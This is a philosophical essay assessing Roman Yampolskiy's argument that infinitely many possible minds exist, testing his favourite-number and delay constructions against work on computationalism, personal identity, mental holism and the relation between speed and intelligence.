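# Counting infinite families of possible minds by varying knowledge, speed or sensors

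## Mind designs as programs, and what it means to count them

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2014) argued in *The Universe of Minds* that there are infinitely many possible minds, meaning minds that could exist whether or not anyone ever builds them. He supported the claim with three short constructions, each of which starts with one mind and repeatedly changes one small thing about it.

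In the first construction, one copies a mind whose favourite number is N and gives the copy the favourite number N+1. In the second, one inserts a delay after every computing step, with 1 nanosecond in the first mind, 2 in the next, and so on. In the third, one keeps the controlling design the same and attaches more and more sensors or manipulators, such as arms. The resulting number, delay and sensor families have no last member, so if every member counts as a separate mind, there are infinitely many possible minds.

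Most of the difficulty lies in that "if". But the constructions also depend on a mind being something one can copy and edit, like a file, and that assumption needs its own defence.

### Where the argument comes from

In "The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds" (1984), the philosopher Aaron Sloman called on researchers from several disciplines to describe that space together. According to Yampolskiy, Sloman wanted researchers to survey what different minds can do, then explain the findings in terms of virtual machines, which exist as software. Sloman thought the space had many discontinuities, and he hoped people would stop sorting the world into minds and non-minds and look at similarities and differences among "behaving systems". In the 2000s the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky used the image of a map. In an essay on the website Read the Sequences, he asks the reader to picture a "mind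 design space" in which the label "AI" covers a vastly larger region than the label "human".

Yampolskiy presented his work as a further step in Sloman's project, to which he added a count of possible minds. The text first appeared as a preprint in October 2014. A conference version, *The Space of Possible Mind Designs*, was published in 2015 in the proceedings of a meeting on artificial general intelligence in Berlin. His book *Artificial Superintelligence* (2016) has a chapter on the same subject, with a section headed "Infinitude of Minds".

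Seeds of Science published the argument again in 2023. The journal's volunteer reviewers vote and comment on manuscripts, and it prints the useful comments after the article. The reviewers received the manuscript with its 2014 title and abstract unchanged. The published article has a new title, *Taxonomies of Intelligence* (2023), a longer list of references and a reworded abstract, which still describes the space of minds as having "infinite scope". Neither abstract describes the three constructions, so the abstracts show only that the conclusion stayed the same.

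In the 2026 talk *The Space of Possible Minds*, the science writer Philip Ball proposed a unified way of thinking about minds, including any that plants, bacteria or machines might have, and argued against judging other minds by the human one.

### From minds to numbers

Yampolskiy concedes that no universal definition of a mind exists, and works from examples. Humans have minds, many people think that the higher animals do, and he believes that a robot or a program with artificial intelligence would have one too. From these cases he draws a working definition of a mind as an instantiated intelligence with a knowledge base about its environment. "Instantiated" means that the intelligence exists in some body or machine. For "intelligence" he borrows a definition from the AI researcher Shane Legg, roughly the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. He considers only minds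 that can interact with their surroundings and with other minds, so he sets aside panpsychism, the view that all matter has something mind-like about it.

Yampolskiy holds that anyone who accepts materialism, the view that minds are wholly physical, must also accept that accurate software simulations of human and animal minds are possible. These simulations, usually called uploads, are computer programs, and so are artificial agents, whether designed or evolved. He therefore treats the space of all minds as the space of programs that would exhibit intelligence "if properly embodied", and each such program is a mind design.

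Every program can be given its own whole number. A computer stores a program as a finite string of 0s and 1s, which can be read as a number in binary. Two different strings can give the same number (011 and 11 are both three), but writing an extra 1 at the front of every string prevents this. Then 011 becomes 1011, which is eleven, and 11 becomes 111, which is seven. Yampolskiy notes that not every number encodes a mind, since many encode gibberish or a program with no intelligence.

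Something also has to run the string, since, in his words, "a string is not a mind", so he assumes that a universal Turing machine is available. A Turing machine, which Alan Turing described in 1936, is an idealised computer with unlimited time and memory. It reads one symbol at a time, and a finite table of instructions determines whether it then writes a symbol, erases one, or moves one place left or right. A universal Turing machine can imitate any other Turing machine when given a coded description of it. For example, given the description of a machine that adds, together with the numbers 2 and 3, it produces 5. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind* explains that an ordinary personal computer can mimic any Turing machine until its memory runs out. Universal machines can also be very simple. Yampolskiy cites one with four internal states and six symbols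 that needs only 22 instructions.

The Turing machine is an idealisation, so "possible" here means possible in principle. Some mind designs may need more memory than anyone could ever build. A bare Turing machine only reads and writes symbols, whereas the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a mind receives stimulation from its senses and moves muscles. Yampolskiy answers that the body may be virtual. A mind could control an avatar in a simulated world and react to simulated sights and sounds.

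The phrase "properly embodied" requires choosing a machine before asking which strings are minds. Otherwise, somebody could build a machine that runs a complete human upload whenever it reads the single digit 0, and 0 would be a mind design. Using one machine for all strings rules out picking a different machine to suit each string, so a claim about which numbers encode minds has a definite meaning.

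### The step that critics reject

Yampolskiy needs more than materialism to treat minds as programs. A person can believe that minds are wholly physical, and that a computer could simulate one in every detail, and still deny that the simulation would be a mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the standard comparison that a computer simulation of the weather does not really rain. Yampolskiy also needs the computational theory of mind, which holds that the mind is literally a computing system, or a similar view such as functionalism. Functionalists hold that a system has a mind when it has the right functional organisation, whether it is made of neurons or silicon. Yampolskiy states this premise only near the end of his paper, where he writes that the possibility of uploads rests on computationalism and on the idea that the same mind can run on different materials.

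The premise has wide support but also many opponents. In *Computational Theory of Mind*, Colombo (2026) describes the theory as the main paradigm in cognitive science and lists objections to it. Some critics hold that no computing system could be conscious, because consciousness does not reduce to the functional properties of any physical system. Others deny that computing systems can have understanding, common sense or skill. A third group thinks the approach is misguided because the minds of organisms depend on living bodies and their metabolism. Some also doubt that different physical materials can support the same kind of mental state.

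Some of these objections weaken the count more than others. Yampolskiy defines a mind by its intelligence and knowledge, without requiring consciousness. Someone who thinks programs can never be conscious could therefore accept that there are infinitely many minds in his sense, but still think his definition is a poor one. The objection about understanding and common sense is more serious, because it concerns whether a program could have the abilities his definition requires.

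Some minds could be programs even if human minds are not. One program that is a mind is enough to generate an infinite family, provided that changing its favourite number always produces a different mind. The claim that *all* minds fit on one numbered list is much stronger, because any kind of mind that no program can capture might be missing from the list. A critic who exempts only human beings can therefore accept the infinite family and reject the list. A critic who thinks no program could be a mind rejects both, and also denies that the programs in the three families are minds. The rest of the argument assumes that at least some programs are minds.

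### The vocabulary of counting

A set is infinite if no whole number gives its size. The whole numbers are a familiar example, since adding 1 to any of them gives a larger one. The set of all humans who have ever lived, about 100 billion by Yampolskiy's figure, is large but finite.

Two sets are the same size if each member of one can be paired with exactly one member of the other, with none left over. This makes it possible to compare sets without counting them. If every seat in a theatre holds one spectator and nobody is standing, there are as many spectators as seats. An infinite set can be the same size as just part of itself. For example, pairing 1 with 2, 2 with 4, 3 with 6 and so on matches all the whole numbers with just the even ones. In the number family, the matching pairs each whole number N with M_N, the mind whose favourite number is N.

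A set is countable if you can list its members so that each one appears after finitely many places, even if the list never ends. The even numbers are countable because you can list them as 2, 4, 6 and so on. Some infinite sets are not countable. Georg Cantor proved in the nineteenth century that no list can contain all the infinitely long strings of 0s and 1s. Programs are finite strings, so Yampolskiy can say that the set of mind designs is countable as well as infinite.

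The last term is the equivalence relation, a rule for treating things as the same that meets three conditions: everything is the same as itself; if a is the same as b, then b is the same as a; and if a is the same as b and b is the same as c, then a is the same as c. "Born in the same month" is an equivalence relation, and it sorts people into twelve separate classes. "Within a centimetre in height" fails the third condition, because it holds between people of 170.0 and 170.8 centimetres and between people of 170.8 and 171.6, but not between people of 170.0 and 171.6.

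### What varies, and what one counts

Yampolskiy classifies minds by their design, knowledge base and embodiment, and each construction changes one of these. A new favourite number changes the knowledge base. He treats the delay as a change of design and extra sensors as a change of embodiment. "Design" here means how a mind processes information, apart from what it knows, whereas a "mind design" is the whole program, including its stored knowledge. The boundary between design in the narrower sense and knowledge is partly a matter of convention, because instructions and stored facts are both digits in the program's string. He also mentions operating conditions. A person who is drunk, in severe pain or short of sleep may act so differently that, in his view, a different mind is temporarily present.

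Being clear about what one is counting is just as important. Suppose a program P is a mind design. A programmer adds a line to P that the machine never executes, and saves the result as Q. She then runs P on two computers and never runs Q. There are now two program texts but, on most views, only one kind of mind, because P and Q compute the same thing. Depending on how one counts copies, either two minds are running or one mind is running in two places.

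Computer scientists would call the idle line padding, because it changes a program's text but not what the program computes. A programmer could add any number of idle lines, so one mind design is enough to produce infinitely many program texts. This does not show that there are infinitely many *kinds* of mind, which is the interesting claim. Counting kinds requires a rule for deciding when two programs are the same mind, formally an equivalence relation on programs, and the choice of rule can change the answer completely. For example, whole numbers fall into two classes if they are sorted into odd and even, but infinitely many if they are sorted by how many digits they have. There are several rival rules for minds, and infinitely many programs could still fall into a small number of kinds.

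The literature does not always distinguish program texts from kinds of mind. *Artificial Fun* (Ziesche and Yampolskiy, 2016), a paper on which activities different minds could enjoy, describes the space of possible minds as the set of possible cognitive algorithms, and then represents each mind by a numeric string. But many different programs can implement the same algorithm, so a list of strings can contain the same algorithm many times.

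Counting the minds that are actually running is different from counting mind designs. Yampolskiy put the number of living humans at about 7 billion when he wrote. He also mentions the philosopher Nick Bostrom's suggestion that one might instantiate a fraction of a mind, say 0.3 of one. If so, the number of running minds need not be a whole number. Counting running programs also requires a rule for when a physical object is running one. Colombo reports a long-standing worry that walls and buckets of water would qualify as computers under a loose rule.

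None of the three constructions increases the number of running minds, because M_5 can be possible without anyone running it. Yampolskiy blurs the distinction between possible and running minds when he writes that a mind could never be completely destroyed because someone could always regenerate its program from the list of numbers. Only the program text survives in that case, much as a novel's text could survive the loss of every printed copy if someone wrote out the same words again. Yampolskiy defines a mind as an *instantiated* intelligence, so a number on a list is not a mind by his own definition.

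## Changing one fact: the favourite-number argument

Yampolskiy's first construction takes up only a few sentences of his paper. Written out in steps, it runs as follows:

1. There is a mind M whose favourite number is N.
2. Someone could copy M and change only the copy's favourite number, to N+1, and the copy would still be a mind.
3. Two minds that differ in a single known fact are different minds.
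4. One could do the same to the copy, then to the copy's copy, and so on without end.
5. Therefore there are infinitely many possible minds.

Yampolskiy states the third premise as a condition. His proof is meant for anyone who grants that a single difference in knowledge is enough to make two minds distinct.

The second premise is easy to grant, since changing a mind's favourite number from 5 to 6 would not remove its ability to plan and learn. The mathematics is also sound. Each program contains its own number, so different numbers give different programs, and there are infinitely many whole numbers.

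The argument requires every pair of minds to differ, including distant pairs such as M_1 and M_900. Showing that each mind differs from the next would not be enough. In a string of lights that alternate between red and green, every light differs from its neighbour, but there are only two colours. Any two members of the number family differ in exactly one fact, so the third premise applies directly to every pair.

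Each variant computes something different. When asked for its favourite number, M_5 answers "5" and M_6 answers "6". They would compute the same thing only if the programs stored the number and never used it.

Yampolskiy concludes that the set of "mind designs" is infinite. This is correct if a design is a whole program, but in the narrower sense of "design", all members of the number family share one design. The rest of the argument is fairly secure, so whether it succeeds depends on the third premise.

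### What identical twins show

Yampolskiy supports the third premise with the example of identical twins. People generally accept that twins have distinct minds, although both developed from the same genes. He attributes the difference to their separate experiences and knowledge.

But twins differ in far more than one fact. By adulthood they have had different conversations, illnesses and friendships, and their brains are wired differently. At most, twins show that many differences together make two minds, not that any one of those differences would be enough.

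There is also a simpler reason for counting twins as two. *Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984) distinguishes two kinds of sameness. Two white billiard balls may be qualitatively identical, meaning exactly alike, but they are not numerically identical, because there are two of them. Parfit then imagines a machine that makes an exact Replica of him while he stays alive. The two can talk to each other, and when Parfit pinches himself, the Replica feels nothing. They are two people, even though they knew the same things at the start. Twins would likewise be two people even if they knew exactly the same things.

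John Locke also used twins to make a point about identity, in a chapter he added to *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* in 1694, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Locke on Personal Identity* (2019). He argued that punishing a man for something he was never conscious of would be unjust, like punishing one twin for what his brother did without his knowledge. Locke's twins are separate people because neither is conscious of the other's actions. This difference covers everything each of them has ever done, which is much more than a single fact.

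Yampolskiy adds that minds cannot be cloned, since two copies would start having different experiences as soon as they existed. This seems to conflict with the second premise, which relies on copying M. Copying only the program avoids the conflict, because a program that isn't running has no experiences. But then twins are a poor model for the number family, whose members need not be running.

### A fact or a taste

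A favourite number is primarily a taste. Someone whose favourite number is 7 likes it, picks it for lottery tickets and is pleased to see it on a front door. Knowing that 7 is their favourite is separate from having that taste. If a programmer changed only the stored record, the mind might believe its favourite number is 8 but still pick 7. Yampolskiy also defines a mind's knowledge base as knowledge about its environment, which would not include its tastes.

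The argument can avoid this problem by using a plain fact. Suppose M remembers that a friend's telephone number ends in 41, and the copy remembers that it ends in 42. Ten-digit telephone numbers allow only ten billion variants, so an infinite family requires an imaginary telephone system with numbers of any length. If the friend has only one number, at most one variant is right. Philosophers usually hold that people can know only what is true, so the other variants would have false beliefs, not knowledge. One solution is to give each variant its own simulated world in which its number is correct, since Yampolskiy allows virtual surroundings. A simpler one is to let "knowledge" cover any stored information, true or false.

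The new version is as valid as the old one, but its third premise is harder to believe. A taste can seem to be part of who someone is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* notes that, outside philosophy, a person's "identity" often means the properties she feels especially attached to. A favourite number might just qualify, but the last digit of a telephone number would not. When a woman misremembers a digit, her friends say she has made a mistake, not that she has a different mind.

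Later in his paper, Yampolskiy proposes a test for copied minds that treats tastes and facts alike. The original mind questions the copy about personal preferences, passwords and recent dreams, and only a perfect copy should answer every question as the original would. M_6 would fail M_5's test on one question. That would prove M_6 is an imperfect copy of M_5, but it might still be the same mind with one entry changed.

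### Learning and staying the same person

If one fact is enough to separate two minds, it should also separate the earlier and later parts of a single life. If a woman learns a telephone number at noon, then by the third premise she has a different mind in the afternoon from the one she had in the morning. Yampolskiy accepts this consequence, at least for some definitions of "mind". He suggests that a program that improves itself turns itself into a different mind, and says that, taken to the extreme, this implies that simply learning something new turns you into a different mind too.

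This does not fit the way he counts human minds. He puts the total for all of history at about 100 billion, or one per person. If every new fact produced a new mind, each person would have had many thousands, and the total would be far higher.

It also differs from how philosophers have usually thought about persons. For Locke, a person is a thinking being that can consider itself as the same thinking thing at different times and places. She is the same person as far back as she is conscious of her past actions. He compares the passage of time to a change of clothes, which does not turn one man into two. The woman who learned the number at noon can still remember her morning, so for Locke she is the same person, even though she now knows one more fact.

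Forgetting is a bigger problem for this account than learning. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a student pays a fine for overdue library books. As a middle-aged lawyer, she remembers paying it. In old age, she remembers her legal career but nothing of her youth. If memory determined identity, the student would be the lawyer and the lawyer would be the old woman, but the student would not be the old woman. That is impossible because identity is transitive.

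Parfit avoids the problem by counting many kinds of direct psychological connection between a person on one day and a person on another. These include memories of earlier experiences, intentions that are later carried out, and beliefs and desires that persist. Two people on successive days are *strongly connected* if they have at least half as many connections as nearly every actual person has from one day to the next. *Psychological continuity* consists of overlapping chains of strong connections. Such a chain links the old woman to the student, even though she remembers nothing of the student's life.

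Parfit says there may be several thousand direct connections between one day and the next. Suppose the usual number is 5,000, which makes the threshold 2,500. If a mind changes its favourite number overnight and keeps everything else, it loses perhaps one or two connections and remains far above the threshold. Learning a telephone number need not break any connections.

Parfit also considers a more drastic change. A surgeon has a row of switches, each of which replaces a few of Parfit's memories with apparent memories of Napoleon's life. Parfit thinks it is clear that he would survive if the surgeon flipped only the first switch. Flipping all the switches raises a harder problem about chains of small changes, but only the first case matters for the number family, and in that case the person stays the same even though more than one fact has changed.

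Parfit thinks some questions about identity have no definite answer. Suikkanen's *Parfit on Personal Identity and Ethical Theories* describes another of Parfit's examples, in which surgeons gradually replace a person's cells with cells like Greta Garbo's. On Parfit's view, people in the middle of the range are neither definitely the original person nor definitely someone else. People near the start, who have changed only slightly, are still the original person.

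Yampolskiy could accept all of this and reply that he is counting minds, not persons. One person might have a long series of minds, much as he thinks a drunk person temporarily has a different one. This reply is consistent, but it changes the meaning of "mind". A mind would be closer to everything in a person's head at one moment than to something the person keeps for life and improves by learning.

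### A different mind or a different state

Parfit's billiard-ball example suggests a simple way to resolve the disagreement. If he paints a white ball red, it is no longer exactly as it was, but it is still the same ball. Similarly, when people say that a man has been a different person since his accident, they mean that he has changed, not that another man has taken his place. Calling M_6 a "different mind" from M_5 may likewise mean only that it is a mind in a different state.

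A thermostat set to 19 degrees behaves differently from the same thermostat set to 20, but no manufacturer would list the two settings as separate models. Similarly, M could start with 5 as its favourite number, switch to 6 the next day, and so on. With enough time and memory, it could pass through every later member of the number family. The family would then be a list of possible states of one mind, and the argument would show that a mind can have infinitely many states.

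Yampolskiy can reasonably answer that he is comparing programs on a list. No history connects M_5 with M_6 unless somebody runs one and lets it change into the other. This also limits what Locke and Parfit can contribute, because they ask what makes someone at one time the same person as someone at another. Parfit also requires that no one else be continuous with the earlier person in the same way. That condition would fail if someone copied M_5, changed the copy's number and ran both programs.

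Comparing programs requires a standard for when two of them count as the same mind. If any difference in stored information makes a different mind, the third premise is true by definition. Under another possible standard, which considers only how programs reason and not the particular facts they store, the whole number family would count as one mind. The example of twins doesn't support either standard over the other, because twins differ both in what they know and in how their brains work.

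### Whether one changed belief changes the rest

A single fact might matter more than it seems to under mental holism, the theory that a belief's content (what the person believes) depends on how the belief fits into a whole web of other beliefs. In *Holism, Mental and Semantic*, Block contrasts this with two other theories. Atomists hold that each belief has its content independently of the others. Molecularists hold that the content depends on a small part of the web, so that "bachelor", for example, depends only on "man" and "never married".

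For a thoroughgoing holist, a change in the meaning of one word affects the meanings of all the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning Holism* (2014) illustrates this with a chain in which "squirrel" leads to "animal", "animal" to "koala" and "koala" to "Australia". Further chains connect every word with every other.

Block gives an example that closely resembles the number family. Suppose a theory defines each mental state by its causes and effects throughout the mind. When in pain, one person says "darn" and another says "damn". Their pains have different effects, so the theory classes them as different states. Their desires to avoid pain then differ too, as do the beliefs that interact with those desires, until the two people share no mental states. M_5 and M_6 also give different answers to one question, so this theory would imply that they have no mental state in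 common, which would be a good reason to call them different minds.

Block reports an objection by the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore, who argue that holism would rule out ordinary psychological laws. One such law seems to be that believing oneself to be in immediate danger causes a release of adrenalin. If no two people ever have exactly the same belief, they cannot share the belief that the law is about. Holism makes changing one's mind equally puzzling, because someone who stops believing that dogs are good pets also changes what she means by "dogs", so there is no single claim that she first accepted and then rejected.

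Many holists reply that beliefs can be similar without being identical. This makes their view more believable, but it removes most of the support for the third premise, because M_5's beliefs would all be extremely similar to M_6's. "Similar enough" does not work as a standard for counting minds either, because small differences add up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Akeel Bilgrami with another reply, that only some beliefs matter in any given situation. If somebody offers M_5 and M_6 sugar with their coffee, their favourite numbers are irrelevant, and their relevant beliefs could be identical.

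Block's own argument for holism is more limited than the "darn" example. In *An Argument for Holism*, Block (1995) imagines twins, Bruce and Walter, who live in different parts of a country. "Grug" means beer in Bruce's part and whiskey in Walter's. At ten they are exact duplicates, who know little more than that grug is a brownish liquid that makes adults act strangely. By twelve, Bruce has learned that grug is cheap and comes in small cans, while Walter has learned that it is expensive and comes in litre bottles.

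Block is concerned with "narrow" content, which depends only on what is inside the head, so exact duplicates must share it. At ten, the word has the same narrow content for both boys. Block argues that by twelve its content differs between them, so it must have changed for at least one boy and, since their situations are symmetrical, for both. The change came from ordinary learning, of a kind Block says a person can do by reading a newspaper in one sitting.

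Block's argument gives the third premise little support. His conclusion covers only "substantial" differences in belief, and each boy learned several important things about grug. Changing a favourite number from 5 to 6 is a much smaller difference. Block also allows that there may be more than one kind of narrow content, in which case he thinks holism is less of a problem.

Block says that Bruce's "grug" is the same word at ten and at twelve even though its content has changed, like a file to which Bruce has added information. A holist can likewise hold that one mind continues while the contents of its beliefs change. Block also compares holistic mental states to the total state of a computer, including every register in its memory and every cell on its hard disk. This total state rarely lasts or recurs, but we still count the machine as the same computer when one register changes.

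Holism can therefore make the difference between M_5 and M_6 more widespread, but it does not show that the difference creates a second mind. It would also apply to anyone who changes a belief, so it gives no reason to treat the number family differently from ordinary learning.

Atomism offers a stranger kind of support. Fodor, an atomist, accepts that there could be "punctate" minds with only one belief. If such a mind believed only that its favourite number was N, changing N would change everything it believed. But a mind that simple could hardly achieve goals in a wide range of environments, so it would not meet Yampolskiy's definition.

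### The cost of storing the number

Even if every new number makes a new mind, each mind has to store its number somewhere. Writing N in binary takes about log₂ N bits, where log₂ N is the power of 2 needed to get N. The exact number of bits is log₂ N rounded down, plus one. The number 5 is 101 in binary and takes 3 bits, while a thousand takes 10 and a million takes 20. The number of bits grows slowly because each extra bit doubles the range of numbers a mind can store.

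The favourite-number argument needs numbers that rise without limit, but a store of fixed size can hold only finitely many. Suppose a mind, M, keeps its favourite number in a 64-bit store, a common size in modern computers. Each bit can be 0 or 1, so the store can hold 2^64 different patterns, or about 1.8 × 10^19. A programmer who produced one variant every nanosecond would run out after about 585 years. Adding 1 to the largest number would then typically return the store to 0, as when an old car's mileage counter runs past its last digit, and the next mind would be an exact duplicate of the one whose favourite number is 0.

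A larger memory allows more variants, but still a finite number. One gigabyte, or eight billion bits, allows 2^8,000,000,000 variants, a number with about 2.4 billion digits. Because b bits have only 2^b possible patterns, no notation can use them to name more than 2^b different numbers, even though, as Yampolskiy points out, some large numbers have short descriptions, such as 10^13.

Each mind in the number family needs only a finite memory, but any fixed limit on memory rules out all but finitely many of them. Real machines face physical limits on memory, so the argument works only for minds that are possible in principle.

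The storage that N requires also affects the second premise, that each copy differs from M only in its favourite number. Once N is too large for the original store, the programmer has to enlarge the store too. The mind may also become slower at simple tasks that involve the number. At ten digits a second, it would take more than three years to recite a favourite number with a billion digits.

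## Adding a delay after every step

Yampolskiy's second construction leaves a mind's knowledge alone and changes its pace. D_1 waits 1 nanosecond (a billionth of a second) after every computing step, D_2 waits 2, and so on without end. D_0 is the original, which does not wait at all. The argument needs three premises:

1. D_0 is a mind.
2. For every whole number k, a version of D_0 that waits k nanoseconds after each step is still a mind.
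3. Two minds that wait for different lengths of time are different minds.

There is no largest whole number, so there are infinitely many possible minds. Yampolskiy attached a condition to the favourite-number argument but attaches none to this one, saying only that the delays result in an infinite set of different designs. The premise that every copy is still a mind also needs more defence here, because a long enough delay might affect what a mind can do, while a new favourite number hardly does.

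### How slow the family gets

Suppose each step takes t nanoseconds without a delay, and some task takes S steps. D_k spends t + k nanoseconds on each step, so it finishes the task in S(t + k) nanoseconds. If t is 1 and S is a billion, D_0 takes 1 second, D_1 takes 2 seconds and D_9 takes 10 seconds. The mind that waits a billion nanoseconds, or one second, after every step takes about 32 years.

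Each extra nanosecond of delay adds one second to this task, anywhere in the family. Going from D_1 to D_2 raises the time from 2 seconds to 3, which anyone would notice. Far along the family, the same extra second is added to a task that already takes 32 years.

The family is endless only in the direction of slower minds, although Yampolskiy writes that some of its members would be very slow and others "super-fast". No member is faster than D_0, because a delay can't be shorter than zero. An endless family of faster minds would need steps that keep getting shorter. The philosopher David Chalmers describes such a sequence in *The Singularity* (2010). Machines design their own successors, and each generation needs two years of subjective time to produce one that runs twice as fast. The first generation takes two years, the next takes one year, the next six months, and infinitely many generations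 fit into four years. Chalmers adds that the laws of physics would stop this process at some point. No similar limit applies to longer delays, provided that the machine lasts.

### A longer program or a slower clock

A programmer could build D_9 by adding idle instructions that make the machine count down from 9 after each working step. The program then has to contain the number 9, so different delays give different program texts. The number family produces its texts in the same way, with each program containing its favourite number, except that the stored number there controls an answer instead of a wait.

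Only the program's original steps can have delays after them. Idle instructions are computing steps too, so if *every* step needed a delay, each idle step would need its own, and the machine would never get back to work. Yampolskiy also gives the delay in nanoseconds, but he assumes that the programs run on a universal Turing machine, which has no fixed duration for a step. A delay on such a machine can only be a number of extra steps. Those steps take a definite number of nanoseconds only on a physical machine with a definite speed.

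The programmer could also leave the program alone and slow down the processor's clock, the regular signal that sets its pace. According to a commenter on Mogensen's *Why I'm skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights*, an online summary of a philosophy paper, signals then travel through the processor as fast as before, but the gap between rounds of signals gets longer. This produces the delay the construction requires. But D_1 and D_9 now run the same string of 0s and 1s, so counting programs gives only one mind. The delay has also become a change of embodiment, whereas Yampolskiy offers it as proof that there are infinitely many designs.

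One could try to save the slow-clock version by making speed part of the program's definition. The philosopher Daniel Dennett discusses this possibility in *Fast Thinking* (1987), where he mentions lawsuits over whether two differently written programs that do the same things in the world are the same program. He says that if details of embodiment belong to a program's specification, a program is not a purely formal object. D_1 and D_9 would then be two programs, but a string of instructions alone would no longer identify a mind, and the numbered list of minds would have to describe machines as well.

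Even with idle instructions in the text, the size of the delay family depends on the formal standard for when two programs are the same, since some standards include timing and others ignore it. The number family lacks this weakness because M_5 and M_6 answer one question differently, whereas D_9 gives the same answers as D_1, only later, except to questions about timing. If both minds can see a clock and are asked how long they took over a sum, D_9 will report a larger figure.

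### Whether faster minds dominate in proportion

Yampolskiy claims that, in the same environment, faster minds would dominate slower ones "proportionately to the difference in their speed". A mind's speed here depends on how long each step takes as well as the delay after it. If a step takes t nanoseconds, D_k is (t + j)/(t + k) times as fast as D_j. D_1 waits half as long as D_2, but it is only one and a half times as fast if a step takes 1 nanosecond, and only about 1% faster if a step takes 100 nanoseconds. The ratio gets close to j/k when both delays are much longer than a step, so D_1000 is nearly twice as fast as D_2000.

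A faster mind's advantage is proportional to its speed in some contests but not in others. Suppose two minds sort letters for an hour, and each letter takes a billion steps of 1 nanosecond, plus the delays. D_1 sorts 1,800 letters and D_9 sorts 360, so D_1 is five times as fast and does five times as much work. In a race for a single prize, the faster mind wins the whole prize, however small its lead. In a game of chess without a clock, speed gives no advantage because the two minds play the same moves.

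Deadlines break the proportion in another way. Suppose a mind has five and a half seconds to get out of the path of a lorry, and choosing a direction takes a billion steps. D_1 needs 2 seconds and D_3 needs 4, so both escape, even though D_1 is twice as fast. D_4 needs 5 seconds and D_5 needs 6, so only D_4 escapes, even though it is just 1.2 times as fast as D_5. Dennett gives a military example from the 1980s, when the United States was planning a defence against nuclear missiles. He imagines a supporter of the plan who insists that the right software could be written, but admits that it would run a thousand times too slowly to intercept anything. At a thousandth of the required speed, the software would provide no protection.

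### Worlds that wait

A delay does no harm if the world slows down along with the mind. In *The hard problem and the measurement problem* (2020), the physicist Igor Salom describes an extreme case, in which conscious agents live in a simulated world that receives nothing from outside. If the computer slows down, the agents and their surroundings slow down together. A simulated cup that falls off a table still takes the same number of steps to reach the floor, and an agent still takes the same number to catch it. Nothing inside the simulation could reveal the change, so Salom concludes that the computer can be arbitrarily slow.

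He then replaces the computer with a wooden machine, perhaps driven by the wind, that presses Xs and Os into the sand of a huge beach. The marks encode the agents and their world. Someone who arranged a million of the marks into a picture could watch the agents live, though a new frame might appear only once in a thousand years.

Salom uses the beach as a step in his argument that classical physics cannot explain consciousness, since he finds it very hard to believe that wood moving sand could produce a feeling of pain. But his point about speed does not depend on that conclusion. Someone who thinks a fast computer could run a conscious simulation needs a reason to deny that a slow one could, and the simulated agents would never notice the difference in speed.

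Since Yampolskiy allows virtual surroundings, he could place the whole delay family in worlds of this kind. Then every member would be a mind if D_0 is one. But it would be hard to see why they are *different* minds, because they would have the same thoughts in the same order about the same events.

If the world keeps changing during the delays, the members of the family differ in what they can achieve, but the slow ones may no longer qualify as minds. A mind in Yampolskiy's sense has to achieve its goals, and only finitely many members can meet any given deadline (in the lorry example, only D_0 to D_4 would escape).

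One way to keep the whole family is to consider slow worlds as well as fast ones. D_1000 takes 1,001 seconds over the billion-step task and D_1001 takes 1,002, so a deadline halfway between the two would separate them. A suitable deadline would separate any other pair too. A mind that takes 32 years over a decision could not cross a road, but it might manage a slow-growing forest. Yampolskiy mentions the writer Kevin Kelly's idea of "a very slow invisible mind over large physical distances". Each member would then be intelligent in worlds that are slow enough for it, but whether something is a mind would depend partly on its surroundings, which a list of programs leaves out.

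### Whether speed is part of being a mind

Dennett was replying to the philosopher John Searle, who imagined a man in a room following rules for handling Chinese symbols without understanding any Chinese. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, the argument aims to refute functionalism, and counts especially against the computational theory of mind. Searle concluded that running a program is never enough to have a mind, but Dennett thinks the right program is enough if it runs fast enough to control a body. He calls speed "of the essence" for intelligence, because a creature that cannot understand its changing surroundings in time to look after itself is not intelligent in practice, however complex it is.

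He asks the reader to imagine two machines that run the same program, one of them a million times slower and made of beer cans tied together with string. Both compute the same function, but only the fast one can guide a body through the real world. He says we may therefore call the fast one "literally a mind" and deny that the slow one is a mind. If the fast machine is D_0 and each of its steps takes 1 nanosecond, the slow one is D_999,999. On this view, the premise that every delayed copy is still a mind is false in our world.

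But Dennett thinks speed matters only relative to the environment, so he does not believe in a critical speed at which a mind suddenly appears. If the important events around a creature unfolded a hundred times more slowly, its mind could slow down by the same factor and lose nothing.

Dennett also mentions a medical case that makes it harder to deny that D_999,999 is a mind. Some patients with Parkinson's disease appear demented, but researchers have suggested that their brains may be normal apart from being terribly slow. Dennett leaves the question open and says that the condition is equally crippling either way. If the researchers are right, though, few people would say that these patients have no minds. It seems more natural to say that their minds cannot keep up, and the same description would fit D_999,999.

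Chalmers, by contrast, treats speed and intelligence as conceptually independent, so a system that gets faster without changing in any other relevant way does not become more intelligent. Every member of the delay family would then be equally intelligent, which agrees with Yampolskiy's remark that fast and slow minds may have comparable problem-solving abilities.

Chalmers assumes this without argument. Later he stipulates that, for his argument, intelligence is a matter of behaviour, meaning the physical outputs a system produces. These two assumptions fit together only if we ignore when the outputs arrive, since a late output can be much less useful, as when a warning about a lorry comes after the lorry has passed.

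This disagreement comes partly from asking different questions. D_1 and D_9 can solve exactly the same problems if they have unlimited time, but D_1 can solve more of them by a given deadline. Complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require, has theorems about what extra computing time makes possible, but they don't cover D_9's delays because D_9 computes nothing while it waits.

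### What a delay would feel like

If the members of the family are conscious, a delay might affect their experience. If the world keeps running during the delay, everything, including the second hand of a clock, would seem to move five times as fast to D_9 as it does to D_1.

*The Subject in Subjective Time*, a master's thesis in bioethics, considers a warlock whose spell slows down every process in a person's mind. It argues that the person's experience must slow down too, because otherwise they could experience a conversation before it took place.

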